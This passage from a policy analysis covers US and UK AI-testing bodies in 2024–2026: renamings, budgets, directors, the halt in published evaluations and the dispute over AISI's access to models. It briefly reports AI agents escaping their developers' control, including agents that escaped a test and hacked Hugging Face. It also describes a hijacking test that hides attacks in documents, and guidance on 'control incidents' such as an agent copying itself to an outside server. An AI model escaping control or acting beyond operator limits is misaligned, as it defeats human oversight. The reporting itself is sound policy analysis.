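The reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no test of political narratives, so the most openly political part of the 2025 work seems to have faded. Competition with China remained a concern. The GLM-5.2 report includes the developer's revenue ($105 million in 2025) and market value (about $65 billion), which would be more relevant to trade policy than to safety engineering. The tests, which cover hacking, biology and safeguards, remain close to those of 2024.

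### Guidance and standards

Of the centre's work, its guidance best fits its second name. By May 2026, NIST had listed an initiative on AI agents among the centre's projects. The initiative aims for people to adopt agents with confidence, for agents to work securely for their users, and for agents from different makers to work together. The second aim concerns security, but the other two are what an industry wants from a standards body.

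The centre's private hijacking test gives some idea of what a security standard for agents might cover. Researchers place an agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, hide an attack in one of them, and count how often the agent carries out the attacker's task, fully or in part. A voluntary standard could require developers to run such a test and publish the result, which would help users who cannot test an agent themselves.

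Two other documents concern methods. NIST AI 800-3 advises evaluators to be explicit about the statistical model behind their results. The centre's own PortBench results illustrate the need for this. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 43.8%, with standard errors of 4.5 and 5.4 points. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points, more than three times the difference, so the results don't establish which model is better. NIST AI 800-4 collects current practices and problems in monitoring AI systems after deployment.

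By early November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing reports, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026), but it released its draft guidance on uplift later that month. Work on this subject dates back to the old institute's 2024 draft on misuse and has continued through two changes of name.

### DualChem, a test that began under the first name

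Work on DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published in October 2026, continued through all three names. Scale and the old institute announced their research agreement in February 2025, four months before Lutnick's statement. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the idea came from conversations when the institute was new. Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry.

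The government was interested in the subject before the agreement. In 2024 the institute asked outside experts how to evaluate AI models for chemistry and biology, including which benchmarks existed for the models' dual-use abilities. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) is one of the replies, written while Biden was still president.

DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as how to design and make molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Earlier benchmarks mostly consisted of obviously harmful requests. Scale instead wanted realistic questions whose purpose is ambiguous, because the same procedure can make a useful substance or a dangerous one.

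Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark's 600 questions. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, the models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question was, and when they recognised a question as dual-use, they usually answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

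These scores measure what a model knows and when it refuses. Sehwag said the team also wanted to study how much help a novice gets, but a question set alone can't measure that. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that a test of dangerous abilities should establish what risk a model adds beyond the tools a person already has. A novice with a textbook and a search engine might answer many of the questions without the model. Someone who knows the right procedure may still lack the equipment, ingredients or skill to carry it out.

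Scale, which built the test, sells evaluation services to governments and businesses, so it benefits if officials decide they need more tests. Fenkell said the company could "easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. The questions are secret, for the same good reason as PortBench's, so outsiders can't check whether they are sound or whether Scale graded the answers fairly, though another laboratory could if it had access to the questions.

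The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on developers' own evaluations or on testers that developers choose. DualChem is a partial exception, since the government chose the subject and worked on the test with Scale. Fenkell also accepted that the government has to interpret the results and make the policy decisions. The project is good evidence of continuity in what the US centre studies. It also reflects the centre's reliance on private companies, which began before the first renaming.

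### Work with defence and intelligence agencies

The White House gave the centre several jobs alongside the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Some of these jobs come much closer than others to approving AI for military use.

| Task in the 2025 plan | Who leads or takes part | Closeness to approving military systems |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models for hacking and weapons risks | The centre, with expert agencies | Not close: this is threat testing |
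| Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | The centre, with national security agencies | Not close: this is threat testing |
| Gather and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | Intelligence agencies, the centre, the energy department and White House bodies | Not close |
| Protect developers' models from hackers and insiders | Defence and homeland security departments, the centre, intelligence agencies | Not close |
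| Research on interpretability, control and resistance to attack | DARPA, with the centre and the National Science Foundation | Indirect: the results could make military AI more reliable |
| Write a standard on AI assurance for intelligence agencies | The Director of National Intelligence, consulting the Pentagon and the centre | Closest: agencies could use it to decide what to accept |

These assignments don't show that the work took place. Shared testing is the best documented, since the Pentagon already belonged to the centre's TRAINS Taskforce. NIST also says other federal agencies, which it doesn't name, helped build private benchmarks for the DeepSeek evaluation.

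The centre has also begun advising on purchasing, at least for civilian use. It signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to support evaluating AI during procurement. The memorandum covers USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to AI models. This goes further than anything AISI has agreed to, because a buyer can treat a good result as a reason to buy. If the Pentagon relied on the same evaluations, the centre could give the "clean chit" that Khlaaf feared without testing a military system.

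However, the White House kept the main arrangement it had inherited from Biden, in which the centre writes guidelines and each agency evaluates AI for its "distinct missions and operations". The armed forces therefore still judge whether a system is good enough for them. Under the plan, NIST as a whole is also to help the Pentagon refine its frameworks for responsible AI. A risk threshold is more likely to rise or fall in those frameworks than in the centre's tests of Chinese chatbots.

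The plan's language can support either side of the argument about co-option. The White House wanted the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI, the pressure Khlaaf and West warned about. It also wanted that AI to be secure and reliable, and it proposed funding research because current models are too unpredictable. It would have had less reason to fund this research if it simply wanted to lower standards. Khlaaf and West could reply that adoption was going ahead before the research had produced results. The wording of the intelligence agencies' assurance standard would be better evidence than either argument, particularly if it sets a maximum failure rate and bars systems that exceed it.

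## April to November 2026: the US centre's directors, budget and third name

The US centre had three heads between April and July 2026. The first, Collin Burns, lasted four days. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) summarises a report in The Hill that the White House pushed Burns out because of his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The news came out on the 20th, and a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed the resignation without giving a reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became the centre's acting director as well, and he still held both jobs in November.

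Burns's ties to Anthropic, whose models the centre tests, would have been a fair reason not to appoint him. But officials presumably knew about them when they hired him, and they could have kept him away from tests of Anthropic's models. If The Hill is right, the White House removed the head of a technical laboratory because of a political quarrel with one developer. That is hard to call capture by the industry as a whole, though Anthropic's competitors may not have objected.

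Fall's departure is weaker evidence of a quarrel, because The Hill also reported that his job was always meant to be temporary. The long vacancy afterwards is more informative. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had stepped down in March, and nobody had replaced him when Fall left. The centre may therefore have had no obvious ally in the White House to press for a new director.

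### The halt in publication

On 10 June, Hsiao reported that several unnamed people said the Trump administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do (*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026).

The centre's publications seem to conflict with this account. On 17 July, five weeks later, NIST released the assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, with hacking scores for three American models in its appendix. The centre and AISI also published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 that month. Either the instruction was narrower than the unnamed people believed, or officials did not apply it immediately.

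The reports seem to have stopped after that. In August members of Congress began to ask why the centre was no longer publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed, according to ABC News. In late November the NIST page about the centre still featured the July assessment.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a table that ranks models by hacking skill could help an attacker choose one. But AISI was publishing critical results about named American models that same September, so a government laboratory can evidently do so without revealing much that is sensitive. The halt is also hard to square with the idea that the centre had become a publicity office for American AI companies, because they too lost the publicity from its reports, which had mostly made their models look better than Chinese ones.

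Since the halt, the centre has continued to publish guidance on how to test AI models, but outsiders no longer see the test results. It released guidance in October, and its draft on measuring uplift is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST.

### The National Security Agency's new role

In the same month as the reported instruction, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He rejected "overly burdensome regulation" in its first sentence, but added that advanced AI raised new national security considerations that agencies should handle together.

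According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the order put the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury, and the homeland security department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of a voluntary framework for developers. The three agencies would develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA would use to decide which new models count as frontier models. A company could ask whether a model it was still building was likely to qualify.

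The US centre was not one of the three, although the Commerce Department had called it industry's main government contact for testing. PYMNTS noted that the White House also left it out when naming the agencies behind Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

Biden's 2024 memorandum had already assigned the NSA to run classified tests of models' hacking ability, while the centre led the unclassified testing. Under Trump's order, the NSA now decides which models the framework covers.

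Outsiders know little about how the framework operates. Officials completed it in August, but the White House had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House's cyber office later declined to hand over key documents.

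### Informal reports to the White House

In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to avoid repercussions for current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. The claim is plausible, but so far only these two people have made it, and no documents support it.

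Critics fear that politicians will influence the centre's judgements about cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and that its findings will be altered or toned down to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh, who works on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, told the AP that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

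The AP called the centre an "independent division" of the Commerce Department, which makes the change sound bigger than it was. The centre has always been an office within an agency of the department, whose secretary answers to the president. Lutnick had renamed it in 2025 under Trump's direction, and the White House had apparently removed Burns months before anyone asked for informal reports.

Reporting to the White House wasn't new in principle either, since Biden's memorandum had required the centre to report its findings to the president at least once a year. The informality of the conversations is a better reason for concern than the White House's involvement. Congress can request a written report, and a later official can compare it with the test data. A conversation may leave no record, so if an official asked the centre to soften a finding, outsiders probably wouldn't find out.

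The hopeful view has some basis. AISI's directors wrote directly to the British prime minister that same month, and the attention probably strengthened their institute. But the prime minister published their letter, and AISI kept publishing its test results. The American arrangement would look much better if the centre started publishing its evaluations again.

In its statement to the AP, the White House pointed instead to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers, and to his new "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads that group. In September Trump had also asked the leading AI companies to agree to "tremendous self-policing". By November his administration had not said how it would check whether they were doing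 it, though the centre would be an obvious choice for that job.

### Where the third name came from

Trump's order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), required departments across the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents wherever the law allowed. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that they did not have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. Trump also said that people who kept saying "artificial intelligence" were "the enemy".

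Trump defined "Super Intelligence" using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That includes systems as simple as spam filters, whereas AI developers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The centre's new name therefore doesn't mean it now works on a more advanced kind of system.

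By the next afternoon, NIST officials had put the new term on *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's general page on AI, though they kept "AI" in the title of its risk management framework. By mid-October they were using the centre's new name in guidance written with two other agencies. On 28 October FedScoop called the centre "recently renamed". The name therefore changed within about two and a half weeks after the order.

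Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the Pentagon had to adopt the term too. So did the State and Energy departments. Compliance was patchy. When the Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence", half of the 12 science projects on its list still had "AI" in their names. Many offices had to change their wording, so the centre's third name is not evidence of a plan for the centre in particular.

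Simply replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". Whoever chose the longer name probably put "Innovation" before "Standards" to keep the abbreviation close to the old one, rather than to signal a new ranking of priorities, since CAISSI differs from CAISI by a single letter. British ministers had similarly kept the initials AISI when they renamed the UK institute.

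The centre kept the same six duties, and officials barely changed the wording. The NIST page still describes them in the future tense ("will serve"), 17 months after Lutnick announced them. It still refers to the Department of Defense, although Trump had ordered that department to call itself the Department of War.

NIST had already dropped "Safety" from its consortium's name in May, four months before Trump's order, so the order did not cause that change. The consortium's new name, unlike the centre's third, came with a new stated focus on innovation and adoption.

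### Loss of control returns

The October guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), is the best evidence of what the centre did under its third name. It advises companies on what to do when an AI agent does something that nobody told it to do during training or testing.

They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that get around the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. For example, if an agent asked to fix a bug copies itself to an outside server, that is a control incident if the agent did it unprompted, but a hijacking if a hacker hid the instruction in the code.

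The agencies recommend ten voluntary practices in five stages. A company should prepare technical controls and staff, watch for unexpected activity, keep evidence and shut the agent down, check that containment works before restarting, and report what happened to the people affected, the government and the public.

This is loss of control by any reasonable definition, and it is still missing from the centre's listed duties. The omission mattered less than it appeared to in June 2025, because officials evidently felt free to go beyond the list. Neither the centre's name nor its duties gave them a reason to return to the subject, so they probably did so because AI agents had escaped their developers' control several times in 2026.

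The guidance is limited to advice for companies and contains no test of whether any particular model tends to cause such incidents. The agencies also treat the problem largely as an extension of cybersecurity and build on NIST's existing advice about computer incidents. The British government took a similar approach that month.

### The budget and the House bill

Congress kept the cap on the centre's funding at $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, even though the White House's 2025 action plan had given it much more to do. ABC News reported that this was about one-eighth of AISI's budget. If an experienced evaluator costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and no computing, compared with more than 100 technical staff at AISI.

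By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which some members of Congress also wanted. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would make the centre permanent in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Congress would still have to approve the actual funding each year.

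Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed $100 million a year, which would have given the centre a larger budget than AISI, then withdrew the amendment because he thought nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more than $20 million but did not want the amount to endanger the bill.

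In late November the centre was still using a different name and, according to the AP, still receiving $10 million a year, so the bill had not become law. If it doesn't pass both chambers before this Congress ends in early January 2027, Obernolte will have to introduce it again. He and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are also drafting a broader AI bill that would include the centre. That bill would override many state AI laws, so some of the centre's supporters may oppose it.

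A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close the centre or change its duties through a press release, but it might not protect a director from being dismissed after four days.

The bill could also leave the centre with two sets of terms. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and changes to laws that mention AI. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, said in early December that Congress would not use "SI" for ordinary AI systems.

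### What a name can show

| Name | Origin | Listed duties | Money per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department, 2023 | Set out most fully in Biden's memorandum | Up to $10 million |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Lutnick, June 2025 | Several dropped, three added | Up to $10 million |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Trump's order on terminology, autumn 2026 | Same as before | About $10 million |
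| Center for AI Security and Innovation (proposed) | Obernolte's bill, June 2026 | Would have a basis in law | $20 million authorised |

Only one of the two renamings that took effect came with new duties. Even in 2025, nobody could have inferred from the words "standards and innovation" that the centre would test Chinese models for propaganda. Some of the largest changes of 2026, such as the end of published evaluations and the return of loss of control as a topic, were unrelated to any change of name.

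A name is weak evidence about a mission mainly because it is easy to change. Lutnick could drop "safety" without hiring or dismissing anyone. A government has to give something up to provide a budget, appoint a permanent director or publish an embarrassing result, so each of these is better evidence of what it wants.

The names show whom politicians were trying to please. Lutnick's choice suited an administration that disliked talk of safety, and the third name drew on a phrase the president had come to like. Obernolte proposed "Advancement and Reliability" under Biden and "Security" under Trump, but both times he wanted much the same permanent technical office inside NIST.

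### Neglect or co-option

Simple neglect explains the vacancy, the unrevised list of duties and the centre's absence from Gold Eagle. It explains the budget too, though Congress shares the blame for that and had kept the centre small before Lutnick renamed it.

But the White House did care who tested AI models and who saw the results. It removed a director within days, reportedly stopped the centre's reports and wanted its staff to report informally. In the autumn it asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI for a time.

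Co-option by industry explains only part of the centre's weakness. OpenAI was asking for a stronger centre, and Anthropic had signed a letter in 2025 asking for more money for it. A developer that wanted a harmless tester would be fairly content with a centre that can't block a release and no longer publishes evaluations. The two companies' support is evidence against the idea that they arranged the centre's weakness, though it doesn't prove that the centre is independent of them.

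The centre is also poorly suited to the co-option that Khlaaf and West described, because a small office with a part-time head and no published results would give a duty holder little cover for an unreliable military system. Their worry applies better to the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, judges models with a secret benchmark and has a professional interest in hacking. Even so, deciding that a model counts as a frontier model is very different from approving it for a military task.

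Leicht's fear that security measures would put AI in the hands of intelligence agencies and political appointees fits the events of 2026 more closely. The administration left the centre short of money and leadership, took more control over what the centre told outsiders, and gave an intelligence agency the deciding role in the new framework. If this reading is right, Obernolte's $100 million would have solved only part of the problem, because the government could still have kept a better-funded centre's findings from everyone outside it.

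## 2024 to 2026: other countries' institutes and the dispute over access to models

Most other countries' institutes kept their names. They would probably have changed them if Washington had pressed all its allies to drop the word "safety", or if governments everywhere had tired of it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like AISI, which Britain often helped to set up. The table lists six national bodies and the European Union's AI Office, and none of the seven seems to have changed its name.

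| Country or union | Name | Founded |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office | January 2024 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | May 2024 |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 |
| France | National Institute for the Evaluation and *Sécurité* of AI (INESIA) | January 2025 |
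| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 |

Australia is the most informative case. Its government announced an "AI Safety Institute" nine months after Kyle's speech in Munich and five months after Lutnick's statement, when officials must have known what the Trump administration thought of the word "safety". Australia also relies on the United States for its defence. If the US government was pressing its allies to avoid the word, it either didn't press Australia or failed to persuade it.

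The French government announced INESIA on 31 January 2025, two weeks before Kyle announced AISI's new name in Munich, so it could not have been copying the British change. The name is weak evidence of the institute's priorities, because *sécurité* can mean either safety or security. The French use it for road safety and national security, and French law defines nuclear *sécurité* to include both preventing accidents and protecting against malicious acts. Canada's institute has "safety" in its English name and *sécurité* in its French one.

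The French prime minister's office for defence and national security and the economy ministry jointly steer INESIA, whose members include the national cybersecurity agency. France therefore put AI testing partly under national security officials from the start.

This pattern mostly supports the view that each country made its own choice. It is weaker evidence about Britain, because AISI's work depended more on early access to American models than the work of Singapore's or Canada's institutes did. British ministers therefore had a stronger reason to choose a word that the US government liked.

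### The network drops "safety"

In November 2024, the institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a meeting in San Francisco. Its ten members were Britain, the United States, Kenya and the seven in the table. The US centre was the first chair. For the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to see how far results depend on who runs the test. In later rounds, members tested models in several languages and looked at AI agents.

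In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. It is unclear who proposed the new name. The United States may well have requested it, since the administration had already removed "safety" from the name of its own centre, but the old name also no longer fit the members. By then only five of the ten had a body called a safety institute, or plans for one, and Britain was not one of the five.

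The network's new name contains neither "safety" nor "security". It looks like a compromise between governments that disagreed about both words but still wanted to compare test methods. The members had mainly been doing that already, and they continued to do it. American politics probably influenced this name more than any of the national institutes' names, because the network needed the country where most of the leading developers are based. The practical links between the institutes depend little on the name. Several institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

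### AISI loses early access

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. AISI had not tested it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that similar American organisations had been able to test the model, and that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release testing.

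On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, made the request. The stated aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official put the reason more bluntly, telling Politico "Because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

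The policy can't have been making AISI wait until after launches for very long. On 8 July Narayan, the AI minister, had told Parliament that AISI was receiving recent frontier models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. American agencies may have tested those models first too, but they evidently finished early enough for AISI to do its own tests before release.

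On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that lobbying by Narayan had changed the administration's mind and that AISI could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

Much of this account rests on people whom the newspapers did not name:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations | Anthropic's own launch announcement |
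| AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its launch | *Financial Times* report; AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access |
| The White House asked both companies to wait | Two unnamed sources in Politico, one of them a senior US official; an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
| Anthropic complied | Politico's reading of events; Anthropic declined to comment |
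| OpenAI complied | Not established; OpenAI declined to comment |
| The White House withdrew the request | *The Telegraph*; partial support from a British government announcement |
| Narayan's lobbying brought this about | *The Telegraph* |

The request itself is fairly well supported because officials from both governments confirmed it. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, identifies Politico's other source only as a person familiar with the matter.

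The best evidence for the reversal is the Cabinet Office's press release of 12 October, in which the government said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models after working with developers and the US government. This fits *The Telegraph*'s account, but ministers did not mention that anyone had withheld a model. Reuters asked Trump's representatives and the two companies about the reversal, but they did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

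### What each company did

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access "as quickly as possible". This suggests that the company was waiting for the government's agreement and had not decided by itself to stop working with AISI.

On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) counts Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. But Kelly relied on Politico for this, and neither company had replied to him when the article appeared. AISI published test results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, so OpenAI had not withheld every model from the institute, though those tests could have taken place before the request.

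Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the reports in Politico and *The Telegraph*. Nobody has published when the request began and ended. The interruption was probably longer for Anthropic's models, because Mythos 5.1 came out 40 days before *The Telegraph*'s report and AISI would normally have started testing it before the launch.

"Reversal" may also be too strong a word. The White House had asked the companies to wait for an American review, not to exclude AISI permanently, so some of the access could have returned because the reviews were complete. *The Telegraph*, however, reports that the administration withdrew the request itself. If the request still stands, AISI will have to wait again for the next model.

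### How good the security reason was

The stated reason makes some sense for a model like Mythos 5.1. A model very good at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and whoever gets it first can repair their own systems before others find the flaws. Each additional organisation with a copy, or with access to a version with weak safeguards, is also another possible source of a leak.

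The reason is much weaker for models about to go on general sale. Once Opus 5.5 was public, criminals could try to misuse it, and British scientists could examine it like any other customer. Withholding it from AISI until then would have protected American systems for a few weeks at most, and Anthropic would have lost a second team looking for weaknesses it could fix before release. AISI would also have lacked the special access that developers give testers, such as versions that refuse fewer requests.

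Butcher recounts that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told *The Guardian* that the AI companies themselves lacked the security to stop a hostile state from stealing their models. A leak through AISI therefore doesn't seem to have been the largest risk, and an American review before British testing does nothing to prevent theft from the companies.

The senior official's remark about American companies is a claim that the home government should get access first. It isn't a security argument, because it would apply equally to a model that was no use to a hacker.

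### Who controls access

AISI's voluntary agreements are with companies whose home government has not promised to let them cooperate. The British and American governments agreed in 2024 to make their institutes' testing compatible, but this evidently did not guarantee AISI access to a model.

The White House, by contrast, could make its requests hard to refuse. In June it had used export controls to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company that had faced such controls, or seen a competitor face them, would think carefully before refusing a request in September.

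The administration had also begun to influence which private organisations got new models. In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the government was now choosing who could join companies' early-access programmes for models with strong hacking abilities. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, connects this to Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. An official denied that the White House approves companies' releases, although it had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). By September AISI was one of many organisations whose access depended partly on the US government, so the request doesn't need an explanation specific to Britain.

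Oddly, *The Telegraph*'s report included Google DeepMind, while Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. If the request did cover DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned, the US government was influencing whether a London laboratory could show its models to the British government.

Problems with access predate the Trump administration. Computer Weekly reported that, before the 2024 election, MPs were worried by reports that AISI could not get some models before release, despite the promises companies had made at Bletchley. The companies appear to have been the obstacle then. Under a voluntary system, either the companies or the US administration can obstruct access, and a British minister has to deal with each differently.

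### Did the focus on security help or hurt?

Treating model testing as a matter of national security probably made the United States more likely to claim first access to models. Advance knowledge of a hacking tool is most useful to a government that has it alone, so officials who think of a model as such a tool will want to see it before their allies do. By contrast, governments rarely mind if a foreign laboratory crash-tests a car first, because the results are just as useful when others have them too.

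The word "security" can't have mattered much. The Biden administration already described this testing as a national security task in 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested a Claude model before its release. By 2026, models were far better at hacking and a different administration was in office. The White House would very likely have wanted to examine Mythos 5.1 first even if AISI had still been called the AI Safety Institute.

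A shared focus on security did not protect AISI in September either. Vance had promised in Paris to work with allies to keep dangerous AI from adversaries, and a British "security" institute that studied hacking and chemical weapons should have been the kind of partner he meant, but it still had to wait. Kyle may have chosen the name partly to keep AISI's place in Washington's plans, but the name did not guarantee it.

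The focus may have helped AISI get its access back. An institute that finds weaknesses in American models is useful to American agencies. Narayan could have made that argument, but neither *The Telegraph* nor the government has disclosed what he said. Reuters saw the decision as part of a wider softening, since two days earlier Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents (The Straits Times). If so, AISI may have regained access for reasons that had little to do with its name or its usefulness.

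### Should AISI have a legal right to models?

The dispute came when ministers were already under pressure to replace voluntary promises with law. After OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan on 4 September whether the promises were still sufficient. In a letter to another committee on 23 September, the day before Politico's report, Narayan (2026) wrote that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This was slightly firmer than his position in July, when he told Parliament that legislation could eventually play a part.

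Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech on 12 October, the day after *The Telegraph*'s report. He compared AISI to the four factory inspectors whose posts Parliament created in 1833 because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without people to enforce them. He used the comparison to argue for expertise inside government. It is at least as good an argument for legal powers, since those inspectors had a right to enter the factories and AISI has no equivalent right.

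The campaign group ControlAI proposes the most far-reaching change, making AISI an independent regulator with authority to enforce safety standards for frontier models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for statutory access in November. It pointed out that voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents or act when AISI's assessment differs from their own. A right to test models would not solve either problem.

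The main objection to making AISI a regulator is that developers would trust it less. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supports a narrow law on frontier AI and making AISI independent of ministers, but argues that regulatory powers would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. A developer that expects a fine is likely to hand over only what the law requires. At present, AISI's researchers can ask for unusual versions of a model and discuss unfinished findings with the people who built it.

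This is a good argument against letting AISI punish companies, but a weaker one against legally requiring them to give it access to their models. Parliament could create that requirement and have a different body enforce it. AISI would remain a laboratory, although companies might still become more guarded if its findings could lead the other body to penalise them.

A second objection is that the government has preferred to regulate AI where people use it. Narayan repeated in April 2026 that this was right for "the vast majority" of systems (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This approach is reasonable for a hiring tool or a medical device, which an existing regulator can judge in its setting, but it does not help much with a general model that could assist a hacker anywhere. Narayan's wording also leaves room to treat a few frontier models differently.

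The hardest problem is jurisdiction. As the committee noted, most of the leading models are developed by American and Chinese firms beyond Britain's legal reach. Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it can't order a company in San Francisco to break American export controls. A law requiring tests before sale would have meant that Anthropic couldn't launch Opus 5.5 in Britain until AISI had tested it, even if the model launched earlier elsewhere. The law would not have affected Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations.

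Ministers seem to have noticed this limit, because the clause they proposed in October would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Using that power against a company whose own government objects would be harder than putting it into law, and the US centre has standing instructions to oppose foreign rules that the US government considers burdensome.

The EU's AI Act is a partial test of using law to secure access to models. It lets the AI Office demand access to general-purpose models on the European market to evaluate them, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers were due to take effect in August 2026. The EU has a much larger market than Britain, so a company has more to lose by staying out of it. But the Act, too, gives the EU little power over a model that a company releases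 only in the United States.

A written agreement between the UK and US governments would address the September problem more directly than an Act of Parliament. It could set a maximum time for the American review, after which AISI would receive the model. It would still depend on the goodwill of whoever was president, and it would not help if a developer refused access for its own reasons, so it would complement a British law rather than replace one.
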